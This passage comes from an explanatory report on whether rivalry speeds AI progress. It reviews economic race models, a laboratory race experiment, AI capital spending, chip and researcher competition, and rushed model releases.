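A second settlement dealt with that problem in 1984 by separating the local telephone companies from the rest of Bell. Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022), in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, found that patenting in telecommunications then rose by 19% compared with similar technologies, with a 95% interval from 7% to 31%. Patents from Bell and its successors fell by 24%, but the number of top inventions among them did not fall. The industry also tried a wider range of technical approaches. Its research spending rose too, which makes it less likely that companies were just patenting more of what they already did.

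These results count against the idea that an industry progresses fastest when one firm controls it. They are weaker evidence against concentrating research. Patents measure the amount of invention, not how quickly the best technology improves, and neither settlement tested whether several smaller laboratories would have invented the transistor sooner. Bell could pay for years of basic science partly because it had the secure income of a regulated monopoly. The case for a single AI project could therefore still hold if the project could keep its staff and funding and someone could make it share what it learned.

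### What carries over to AI

The reason Intel might have moved faster without a competitor applies only weakly to AI. Most customers pay for access to an AI model by subscription or by use, so developers don't have to persuade them to replace a model they already own. Open-weight models are the closest to a durable product, because people can keep running them after better ones appear. The AI market is also growing fast, and Goettler and Gordon's model implies that competition does more for innovation when many buyers are new. Their warning about price competition is more relevant to AI, because if closely matched developers cut prices, they earn less from each improvement.

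AI has more in common with protein research, where being first brings a large reward but coming second is still worth something. Hill and Stein (2025) found in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* that teams that lose a race receive 21% fewer citations. AI developers that fall behind likewise keep some customers. The protein evidence suggests that just believing a rival is close will make a developer hurry, most of all on projects everyone considers important.

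The 20% saving in time comes from projects that use an established method, so applying it directly to AI would be a mistake. Hill and Stein expect competition to shorten projects and lower their quality mainly where researchers agree on which problems matter and steady effort produces better work. A larger training run fits that description fairly well, but the search for a new training method does not.

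Competition lowered the quality of protein structures even though a public archive scored each one. In AI, buyers can compare benchmark scores but can't easily see how reliable or safe a model is, so a developer in a hurry could spend less time on both without losing many sales at first. Faults may be easier to fix than in protein research, since a developer can correct some of them in post-training, but one that began in pre-training could require retraining the model from the start.

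The effect of shared knowledge is harder to predict. In Goettler and Gordon's simulations, a follower that learns nothing from the leader eventually gives up, and the leader then invests less. If the follower learns a great deal, the leader has less to gain from pulling ahead. Two firms outpace a monopolist only when the follower learns a moderate amount. AI developers learn a good deal from one another but keep many of their newest methods secret, and it is unclear whether this counts as a moderate amount.

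Bell's history suggests that wider access to technology helps newcomers most when they can also reach customers. AI start-ups can sell their products more easily than telephone makers could in 1956. But to compete at the frontier, they also need enormous numbers of chips, which access to other companies' methods would not give them.

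## How much faster do developers go in models of the AI race?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of an AI race in which haste can cause a shared disaster. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, and each can improve its chances by taking fewer safety precautions. The danger increases with the number of teams and the hostility between them, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. The model describes how much safety the teams give up but doesn't estimate how many months they save by doing so.

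### A race with a calendar

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) models the takeoff period, the time from AI that automates the engineering of AI to AI that surpasses human experts in every field. In the main scenario, Gan assumes that three competing developers get through this period in 18 months. Gan then calculates that they would take 69 months if a common rule held them all to the pace that is best for them jointly.

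Each developer divides its computing power between serving customers, research that makes its models more capable, and safety research. Gan fixes the safety share at 5%, so a developer chooses only how to split the rest between customers and capability research. Its total computing power doubles every six months regardless of this choice. Quadrupling the computing power used for capability research doubles the speed of progress. The same computing power also produces progress ten times as fast at the end of the takeoff period as at the start, because better AI helps with the research.

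A developer that keeps its research share at *x* finishes after *T* months. With Gan's numbers, the formula for *T* becomes

2^(*T*/12) = 1 + 1.83 × √(0.5/*x*),

where the 1.83 follows from assuming that a 50% share takes 18 months. Halving the share to 25% delays the finish only to 22 months, because a slower developer has more computing power by the time it reaches each level of capability. For the same reason, a developer that cuts its share from 50% to 0.06%, a more than 800-fold reduction, takes less than four times as long.

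### When a racing developer stops speeding up

In Gan's model, delay makes AI safer because safety knowledge builds up over time. Delay also means developers spend more months with dangerous models in use, but in the main scenario the benefit is larger. Gan sums the hazard rate over the whole takeoff period to get the cumulative hazard, *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is then 1 − e^(−*H*). The value of a month, *V*, is the amount by which one more month of delay lowers *H*. When developers spend 50% of their computing power on research, *V* is about 0.083, so delaying all of them by a month would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 73%.

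A developer weighs this against what it gains by finishing sooner. It receives its profits earlier, which is worth the discount rate, *r*, for each month saved. It also improves its chance of winning a prize, such as commercial leadership. Each month of head start multiplies its odds against a rival by e^κ, where κ measures how much the prize depends on finishing early. Gan uses a κ of 0.075, so a developer one year ahead of two equally advanced rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with a third if all three were level. The prize makes up a fraction π of the industry's total value, and the developers keep the rest whoever wins.

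With *N* evenly matched developers, finishing a month earlier raises a developer's expected payoff by the proportion *r* + κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*. It raises the industry's hazard by only *V*/*N*, because each developer accounts for one *N*th of the danger. The developer speeds up until the gain and the cost are equal. Multiplying both by *N* gives the point where it stops:

*V* = *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

Gan sets *N* = 3, *r* = 0.25% and π = 0.5. Finishing a month earlier is then worth 0.25% from receiving profits sooner and 2.5% from better odds of winning the prize, or 2.75% in total. The developer counts only a third of the hazard, so it keeps speeding up until a month of delay would remove a hazard of three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%.

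Under a common rule, the developers all finish together and none improves its odds. The rule also accounts for the whole hazard, so it slows everyone down until *V* has fallen to *r*, or 0.25% a month. A racing developer therefore accepts a month of delay only if it removes at least 33 times as much hazard as the common rule would require.

| Gan's main scenario | Computing power spent on research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
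|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Three developers, prize awarded by lottery | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two developers racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five developers racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

Awarding the prize by lottery removes the contest, but each developer still counts only its own share of the hazard. Gan also tries the reverse, where the contest remains but each developer counts all the hazard its research adds. The research share is then 3.1%, or about 37 months by the formula above. So neither the contest nor the uncounted hazard alone can produce an 18-month race. They reinforce each other because a developer that ignores two-thirds of the hazard it causes gives every gain from speed, including better odds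 of winning the prize, three times as much weight relative to that hazard.

This makes it hard to say how much of the speed is due to the contest. Of the 51-month difference between 18 and 69 months, the contest accounts for 37 months if removed first and 32 if removed second. Gan does the calculation for the probability of catastrophe, where the order matters more. The contest accounts for 91% of that gap if removed first and 39% if removed second, or 65% on average.

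The result also depends on how dangerous AI is. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the common rule allows a research share of 0.72%, and the takeoff period lasts about 48 months. Developers who race then go 2.7 times as fast as those who follow the common rule, compared with 3.8 times in the main scenario.

### How much of the answer is assumed

Gan took the 18 months for competing developers from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, rather than deriving it from the model. The 75% probability of catastrophe comes from the same example. Gan then set the research share at 50% and chose κ so that three racing developers would pick exactly that share. Nobody has measured κ in the AI market. Gan calls the scenario illustrative and says that its numbers do not estimate any developer's capabilities or the risk of catastrophe.

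The model calculates the pace under a common rule, which varies less than the assumed pace of the race. Gan varied the takeoff period at a 50% research share from 9 to 36 months, and the common rule gave between 63 and 84 months. With κ held at 0.075, racing developers took 7 months in the fastest case and 39 in the slowest. Competition therefore makes takeoff nine times as fast in the fastest case and about twice as fast in the slowest. Most of that difference comes from the assumption about how quickly AI can improve.

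Some of Gan's other modeling choices make the common rule very slow. The discount rate is only 3% a year, and developers' revenue from customers during the takeoff period doesn't count in their payoff, so they lose little by waiting. Investors who wanted a higher return would prefer a faster common rule. The rule is also based only on the developers' payoffs, although the public could gain from earlier AI and would suffer in a catastrophe.

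No value of κ makes developers choose a 50% share if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months or the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%. When the probability is that low, developers go past 50% even without a contest, because they want their profits sooner and ignore most of the small hazard they add. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put the risk at 5% to 10%, though the figure for a full-speed takeoff should be higher than one that allows for slower development. Someone who puts the full-speed risk below about 12% can't use this model to blame the contest for the speed.

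### More developers

In Gan's model, a third developer shortens the takeoff period from 27.7 months to 18, and a fourth shortens it to 14.6. Developers go faster with more rivals because each has more competitors to take the prize from and counts a smaller part of the total hazard. A fifth developer makes no difference, because research already uses all the computing power not used for safety.

The second reason depends on the assumption that adding a developer leaves the total hazard unchanged if everyone keeps the same research share. Gan also considers a version in which each new developer adds its own hazard. In that version, adding a fourth developer lowers the stopping point from 8.3% a month to about 8.0%, so each developer goes slightly slower. The total danger still rises because more developers are taking risks.

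Every new developer in Gan's model also brings its own computing power. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead divides a fixed pool of resources among firms racing to be first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental work. Each firm can spend its resources on speed or on safety. When more firms share the pool, each moves resources from safety to speed, so AGI arrives sooner in the model even though rivalry attracts no new money or chips.

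When there are more than a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect reaching AGI to do them more harm than good. Wioletta Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it might as well try to win. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. Below the critical number, it can also make AGI safer, because the firms spend some of the extra resources on safety.

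### Shared findings and one developer's restraint

Gan's most surprising result is that open source would slow developers to the pace of the common rule, with a takeoff period of 69 months. If every developer published its findings at once, nobody could get ahead, and each developer's research would add to a single danger, which that developer would take fully into account.

Gan's model leaves out the usual reason to expect open research to be faster, that people build on one another's work. Shared progress in the model depends on the average of the developers' research shares, not their sum, so three developers that share everything advance no faster than one working alone. Gan also warns that real releases come with a delay, leave some research private and reach foreign rivals. Each of these would bring back part of the reason to race.

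One developer can do much less by slowing down alone. If one of the three cuts its research share to 0.06%, the other two reduce theirs from 50% to 35%. By the formula, they would finish in about 20 months instead of 18. The probability of catastrophe would fall to 57%, a drop 27% as large as the one the common rule achieves.

In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' more hopeful model, a firm that can convincingly commit to going slower and spending more on safety leads its competitors to slow down too. In Gan's model, how rivals respond when one developer slows down slightly depends on how large the prize is compared with what each developer keeps whoever wins. The others become more likely to win, so they have less to gain from going faster. But the contest between them also matters more, which pushes them to speed up. With three developers, these effects cancel out when the prize is exactly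 three times what each developer keeps, the value Gan uses. The rivals would slow down if the prize were larger and speed up if it were smaller.

Requiring more safety research can also make the race faster. In Gan's model, raising every developer's safety share from 5% to 25% made each level of capability less dangerous. The developers responded by raising their research share from 50% to 75%. According to the formula, this brings the end of the takeoff period forward by about two months. The probability of catastrophe still fell, from 75% to 54%.

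### When firms can respond to each other

Gan's developers each choose one research share and keep it for the whole takeoff period, so none can hold back only if the others do. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) allows this by letting two firms change their speeds at any time, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety research advances at a constant speed *g*, which is below 1. There is no danger as long as neither firm's capability gets ahead of safety. Once either firm's capability does, both firms face the risk of a catastrophe that would permanently end their profits.

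A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability improves and shrinks at a lower rate, β, as its rival's capability improves. If both firms race instead of advancing together at speed *g*, each firm's profit grows faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β). When the hazard is below this amount, both firms race and lasting restraint is impossible. If a firm's rival will race regardless, the firm loses more profit growth by slowing down, (1 − *g*)α, because the rival's progress hurts it either way. Racing therefore stops being an equilibrium only when the hazard is above (1 − *g*)α.

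With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, these limits are 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5 the firms race, and above 1 racing is no longer stable but pacing is. Between the two, either outcome can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other. (If the hazard grows as capability gets further ahead of safety, Fudenberg and Koh replace it with the constant hazard that would make racing worth the same.)

In one of their examples, the hazard is 0.9 and one firm has a small lead. If the leader slows down and its rival holds back after catching up, both stay safe permanently. If the rival would keep racing, slowing down until the rival catches up is worth 0.3396 to the leader, while racing immediately is worth 0.3448, so the race continues.

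Pacing is easier to sustain when safety research is faster or firms are more patient, and harder when firms can hide their progress. If a firm's rival sees a new model only when it is deployed, some months after it was built, the firm can secretly speed up and build a lead before the rival reacts. It keeps that lead even if the rival starts racing. At intermediate levels of hazard, pacing survives only if the delay between building and deployment is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators such as METR could help by working inside the companies and reporting on models before their release.

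The model explains when firms race but doesn't estimate how much time racing saves. It assumes that racing firms advance at speed 1 and pacing firms at speed *g*, so with *g* = 0.5 racing is twice as fast.

### Countries in a race

*A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the American policy research organisation RAND, applies similar reasoning to the United States and China. In its model, each country chooses a baseline or an accelerated programme. The first to reach AGI receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If either accelerates, both lose *c* because of the added risk. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates gets there first with probability *x*, which is below one half. Accelerating against a rival that keeps to the baseline therefore adds (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) to a country's expected payoff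 and subtracts *c*.

If *A* is 100, *B* is 40 and *x* is 0.3, the gain is 12. When *c* is 10, each country accelerates whatever the other does. Their chances remain equal and both end up 10 worse off, a prisoner's dilemma. When *c* is 20, neither wants to accelerate first, so mutual caution is stable. Mutual acceleration is also stable, because once one country accelerates, both lose 20 whatever the other does, and holding back would only lower the other's chances. Abraham and colleagues conclude that the countries would need a way to verify each other's restraint.

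In an extension of the model to many rounds, AGI arrives in each round with a fixed probability that is the same whether or not the countries accelerate. Racing can therefore change who gets AGI first and how dangerous it is, but in this model it can't make AGI arrive sooner.

### Why the models disagree

Armstrong and colleagues find that the danger increases when teams know more about one another, while Fudenberg and Koh find that openness helps firms hold back. The results differ because only Fudenberg and Koh let competitors respond to each other. Armstrong's teams choose their precautions once, so a team that learns its rival is close can only cut its precautions further. Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep watching each other, and a firm that knows its rival will notice and retaliate has less reason to speed up.

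Whether a pause is permanent also matters. Another paper by Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), studies firms that can't restart after stopping. When the risk is high compared with profits, each firm would stop if the other did. But if they can't observe each other well, each waits for the other to stop first. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a firm that pauses can resume at any time, which makes it safer to pause first.

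The models disagree about whether a worse disaster would discourage racing. According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), it would not, because the loss appears in every competitor's payoff and so cancels out when each decides when to deploy its system. This makes sense if a competitor would suffer the same loss whether it deployed first or second. In the models of Gan and of Fudenberg and Koh, a developer's own speed affects the chance of disaster, so greater danger gives it a reason to slow down.

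### A race in the laboratory

All but one of these models describe companies that calculate their own interests correctly, and the exception describes countries. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, studied how people behave in a simple race. They recruited participants online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, each player chose Safe development, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps. Unsafe also paid 1.4 units more per round, whatever the other player did.

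The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player who was further ahead won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. A winner could then lose everything. The risk rose with the winner's share of Unsafe choices, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs. People chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and about 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. The 10% group differed from the others by about a third of a standard deviation. The 10% group advanced only slightly faster, at about 1.32 steps a round compared with about 1.28 for the others.

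Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would choose Unsafe less often at 90% than at 60%, and that their attitudes to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. They then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that players copied their opponents. The odds of an Unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had chosen Unsafe in the previous round.

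The evidence is weaker for the title's claim that falling behind drives unsafe development. After both players chose Safe in a round, each step of lead lowered the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the analysis left out players' first-round choices. But among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those who were ahead were estimated to be more likely to choose it again.

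*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) repeats the game with leading language models as players and extends it to more than two companies. The language models followed more extreme policies than people did, so they are poor substitutes for human players in this kind of experiment.

Every participant in the original experiment had a rival, so the experiment can't show whether having a rival makes people go faster. Some might have chosen Unsafe just as often when playing alone, since it paid more in every round. Measuring the effect of competition would require a comparison group that played for the same rewards without a rival.

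## Does rivalry bring AI more money, chips and researchers?

The real industry lies somewhere between Gan's model, in which each new developer adds computing power, and the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which the pool is fixed. Rivalry may persuade investors to pay for chips that nobody would otherwise have made, which would speed up progress at the frontier. It may also lead companies to outbid one another for existing chips and researchers.

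### What the money buys

Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, pay for a large part of the world's AI data centres. Their capital spending, which covers lasting assets such as buildings and chips, was about $410 billion in 2025, according to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that the four companies expect to spend at least 75% more in 2026, and that they raised their plans during the year.

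| Planned capital spending for 2026 | As of January | As of October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $140 billion or more (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $640 billion or more | $720–740 billion |

Only a minority of the computing power this spending buys goes into improving frontier models. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta together used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Cloud customers, smaller developers and the systems that choose which advertisements and posts people see probably used much of the rest. The five laboratories also use some of their computing power to serve customers. If all five divided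 it between research and customers as OpenAI did, their research used less than a quarter of the world total.

| Developer | Period | Research and training | Serving customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2025 | About half | About half |
| Anthropic | 2025 | 60% | 40% |
| Anthropic | First half of 2026 | Most | Less than a third |
| MiniMax | January–September 2025 | 79% | 21% |
| Z.ai | First half of 2025 | 95% | 5% |

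The OpenAI figures come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which also reports that research had a larger share in 2024. The 2025 percentages for Anthropic and for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, are calculated from spending figures that Epoch AI collected. The 2026 entry comes from *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026).

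When chips are short, serving customers can leave less computing power for research, as may have happened at OpenAI in 2025. Anthropic apparently avoided this. Research still used most of its computing power in the first half of 2026, even though its revenue was 14 times that of a year earlier. Anthropic's spending on computing power is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026). Revenue pays for part of this spending, and investors pay for much of the rest. *AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic's financing brought in $110.8 billion in the first half of 2026.

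### Rivals, customers or bigger models

Some executives defend these sums by pointing to the danger of spending too little. On an earnings call in July 2024, Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the risk of underinvesting was dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting. Part of his reason was that Google could find other uses for surplus equipment, which would be true even without rivals. In September 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that wasting a couple of hundred billion dollars would be unfortunate, but that building too slowly was the greater risk. He feared that Meta would be unprepared if AI far beyond human ability arrived early, which is closer to the fear of losing a race. Both men also had shareholders to reassure, so their statements are weak evidence of why their companies spent so much.

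Amazon's executives gave a different reason in October 2026. In remarks that Fitzgerald quotes, they called AI a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity and said it might be "more convenient" to spread the spending over 25 years, but that the world doesn't work that way. They didn't mention rivals, but a company without rivals could spread out its spending more easily, because customers who had to wait could not go elsewhere.

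Customers want more AI than the industry can supply. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes an estimate that the world's capacity to produce tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, grows three- to fourfold a year, while demand grows about tenfold. A monopolist facing that demand would also build data centres, but it would probably charge more and sell less, and so need fewer of them.

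Demand is harder to separate from rivalry in research. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models at most six months old, according to *Anthropic's S-1 in charts* (Azhar, 2026). If the company stopped improving its models, many customers might leave for a competitor. But some of them might have bought little from any company until a model could do their work, so a monopolist would also have a reason to improve its models.

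Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing mentions rivals more directly. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company's main business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its competitors if the plan fails. Companies have to warn investors about such threats, so the warning doesn't show how much Anthropic would spend if the threat were smaller.

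The third possible motive is the expected return from larger models. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) finds that the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. This growth began well before ChatGPT created a mass market, so the present commercial race didn't start it. Developers had found that larger models worked better, and they kept making them larger.

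However, the race may have been necessary to keep the trend going. Training costs rise 3.5-fold a year, which multiplies them by about 1,800 over six years. A research laboratory with no customers and no worried investors could hardly have paid for training in the later years. Rivalry could therefore matter a great deal even if it never visibly changed the trend.

### What happened after ChatGPT and DeepSeek R1

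OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Over the next year, Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, more than quadrupled its AI-related sales. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of newly added chips was growing about sixfold a year in 2023 and has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

The timing makes it very likely that ChatGPT and GPT-4 set off much of the new spending, but it doesn't show how much of that spending came from rivalry. Other companies learned from ChatGPT that OpenAI was ahead of them and that millions of people wanted a chatbot, and either was a reason to buy chips. Some buyers were cloud companies that wanted to rent chips out and had no plan to build a frontier model.

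In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that came close to the best American ones and was reportedly cheap to train. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day because investors feared that AI would need fewer chips. The largest chip buyers still increased their spending. Within three weeks of the release, Meta announced a 2025 budget of $60–65 billion, Alphabet about $75 billion and Amazon about $100 billion, all well above their 2024 spending.

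This counts against the idea that a cheap rival would make the leaders cut back, but it does not prove that R1 made them spend more. Meta made its announcement only four days after the release, and companies plan such budgets over months. R1 also suggested that each dollar of computing power could produce a better model, which is a reason to buy more computing power no matter who makes the discovery. Isolating the effect of rivalry would require an advance by one company that gave the others no new information about customers or technology, and neither event was like that.

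### Turning money into months

How much time does extra money save? Suppose the computing power of the largest training runs grows by a factor of *g* each year. A developer that multiplies its training budget by *m*, at unchanged prices, reaches a given scale earlier by

12 × ln *m* / ln *g* months,

where ln is the natural logarithm. If training compute, as the industry calls this computing power, grows fourfold a year, it doubles every six months. Doubling the budget therefore brings a given scale forward by six months. At the current rate of fivefold a year, the gain is 5.2 months. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold growth, which puts the gain between 6 and 4.6 months.

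Each further doubling saves another 5.2 months but costs twice as much as the one before. A developer that doubles its budget for one training run and then returns to its old plans loses its advantage 5.2 months later, when the trend catches up. To stay 5.2 months ahead, it has to keep spending twice what it had planned.

Rivalry has a larger effect if it makes budgets grow faster every year. Suppose that without it training budgets would grow 2.5-fold a year, a figure invented for illustration, instead of 3.5-fold. Training compute would then grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold. A training run 25 times as large as today's would be two and a half years away instead of two, and one 625 times as large would be five years away instead of four.

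These are months of computing power, but a model's ability also depends on algorithms and data. At a rate of 14 points a year on Epoch's capability index, models gain about 6 points in 5.2 months. If larger training runs accounted for half of those gains, doubling the budget would add about 3 points, or two and a half months of progress. Money can also improve algorithms by paying for experiments. Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs. The 3-point estimate leaves out anything researchers would discover with a larger budget for experiments.

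### When there are few chips to buy

Chip prices have risen in 2026 as companies have bid against each other. By May, the price of renting an AI chip for an hour had risen about 30% that year, and Epoch AI thought OpenAI and Anthropic were the likeliest cause. TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's accounts, shows what one company pays when chips are scarce. Of Anthropic's computing and infrastructure bill of nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, $5 billion was for short-term commitments at prices well above those of its multi-year contracts.

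If doubling a budget pushed prices up by 30%, the developer would get only 1.54 times as much computing power, and the time saved would shrink from 5.2 months to 3.2. In the extreme case, where the leading developers already use every chip and all double their budgets at once, prices would double and nobody would train a larger model.

The industry has not reached that point, because the leading developers can still take chips from other users. OpenAI and Anthropic together used an estimated 15–20% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. In a rough illustration by Epoch AI, they start with 20% and quadruple their computing power each year while the world's total triples, giving them 40% after two and a half years and about 80% within five. Until then, their bids for chips can speed up frontier AI development even if they add nothing to the world's supply. After that, fourfold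 growth would require world spending to more than double every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion.

Some chips have already moved from one competitor to another that was closer to the frontier. In spring 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, and part of its successor, for up to $15 billion a year. The deal added no chips to the world's total.

Higher prices eventually increase supply, as the surge in chip sales in 2023 showed, but building takes time. Epoch AI finds that a data centre drawing a gigawatt of power, roughly what a million American homes use, takes about two years to complete. In October 2026 Microsoft cut its planned spending for the year by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity it still wanted.

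Electricity is a large part of the problem. OpenAI's data centres drew 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later, and the company expects to need more than 10 in 2027. Local opposition makes it harder to find sites. On 3 November 2026 American voters sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures, as Political Wire reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). A developer can take a rejected project to another town, but each move causes a delay that more money can't always make up.

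Better software lets developers run more AI agents on the same chips. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. This would free chips for research if demand grew more slowly than 4.6-fold, but demand has been growing about tenfold, so developers have had little chance to move chips away from serving customers.

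Cash is also getting tighter. The four largest spenders' combined free cash flow, the money left after running costs and capital spending, fell to $62 billion in the year to September 2026, from $209 billion a year earlier. In the latest quarter it was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. Alphabet's market value fell by almost $500 billion after its October results, according to InternetUA's *Техногіганти витратять $750 млрд на штучний інтелект попри уповільнення основного бізнесу* (2026), and the four companies are relying more on debt and share sales. Nolan's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports that Anthropic returned to an operating loss in that quarter.

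Amazon and Alphabet still expect to spend considerably more in 2027. Anthropic has $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing power and related infrastructure, and expects to incur about half of this by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Long contracts like these keep chips from rivals, but they also give suppliers a reason to build factories and power plants they might otherwise consider too risky. If rivalry makes developers sign more such contracts, it will increase the supply of chips around the end of the decade, even though it mostly raises prices today.

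### The contest for researchers

AI researchers are also in short supply, and training new ones takes years. In 2025 Meta set out to hire experienced researchers from its competitors. It paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new laboratory. Mark Zuckerberg personally recruited researchers and offered them enormous pay. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, though he had an interest in making Meta look desperate.

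When a researcher moves from OpenAI to Meta, the number of AI researchers stays the same. The move could still speed up progress at the frontier if the researcher gets more chips or brings an idea that the new employer lacks. Meta promised its recruits "industry-leading levels of compute", so competing for researchers also gave it a reason to buy chips. The move could also slow progress by breaking up a team that worked well or leading the old employer to spend money on keeping its other researchers. Over a longer period, very high pay should draw talented people into AI from other fields.

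Pay is still a smaller cost than computing power. MiniMax spent $48 million on staff in the first three quarters of 2025 and $142 million on computing power for research. In 2025, Anthropic spent about $2.9 billion on staff and all other non-computing costs, and $4.1 billion on computing power for research. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that Anthropic may use part of the proceeds of its stock market listing to hire and keep staff.

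Meta's hiring has not yet made it the leader in AI. It cut about 600 jobs from its AI division in October 2025, and by June 2026 none of its models had set a record on Epoch's index. Its new AI system, Muse, is expensive to run, and in October 2026 the company said it expected to make Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. The recruits may have helped Meta catch up faster, but that would be faster progress by a company behind the leaders.

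## Does rivalry make developers test less and release sooner?

Adding chips and researchers takes years, but a developer under pressure can release an already trained model within days. Before a release, developers normally refine the model, test it for dangerous abilities, add safeguards and write a system card, a public document describing the tests. Rivalry gives them a reason to spend less time on these steps. That gets new models to customers sooner, but it doesn't necessarily make AI improve faster.

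### Two code reds

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google declared a "code red", an internal emergency. According to Goldman (2025), Sundar Pichai warned that ChatGPT could threaten Google's search business. Google already had a conversational model, LaMDA, which it had announced in 2021 but kept out of general use. In March 2023 it opened Bard, a chatbot based on LaMDA, to the public, so the emergency at first mostly widened access to technology Google already had.

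Three years later, on 1 December 2025, Sam Altman declared a code red at OpenAI after Google's Gemini 3 had done well. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reports that Altman called for a "surge" of work on ChatGPT and told staff to delay other projects, including autonomous agents and advertising. The priorities were faster responses, better reliability and more personalisation, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly declares ‘code red’* (2025). These changes improve the product but do little to advance the frontier, and work on agents might have advanced it more.

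TBPN Digest's *OpenAI's 'Code Red' Slack memo* (2025) reports that OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, said the company's internal models already matched or beat Gemini 3. The source is weak because it is a podcast summary, but if the claim is true, OpenAI was behind only in its released models.

S&P Global's *Generative AI Digest* (2026) credits Gemini 3 with starting a flurry of releases, first Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and then OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Both came out within a month of Gemini 3, too short a time to develop a frontier model from scratch. Google's release may have changed their launch dates, but it can't explain most of the two models' capabilities.

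### More frequent releases

In the first week of September 2026, four leading developers released models within three days. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on Tuesday, Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 and Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash on Wednesday, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on Thursday. 21世纪经济报道's *GPT-6、Gemini、Muse密集迭代，大模型王座不再稳固* (2026), a Chinese news report, reports that one model overtook another after five hours.

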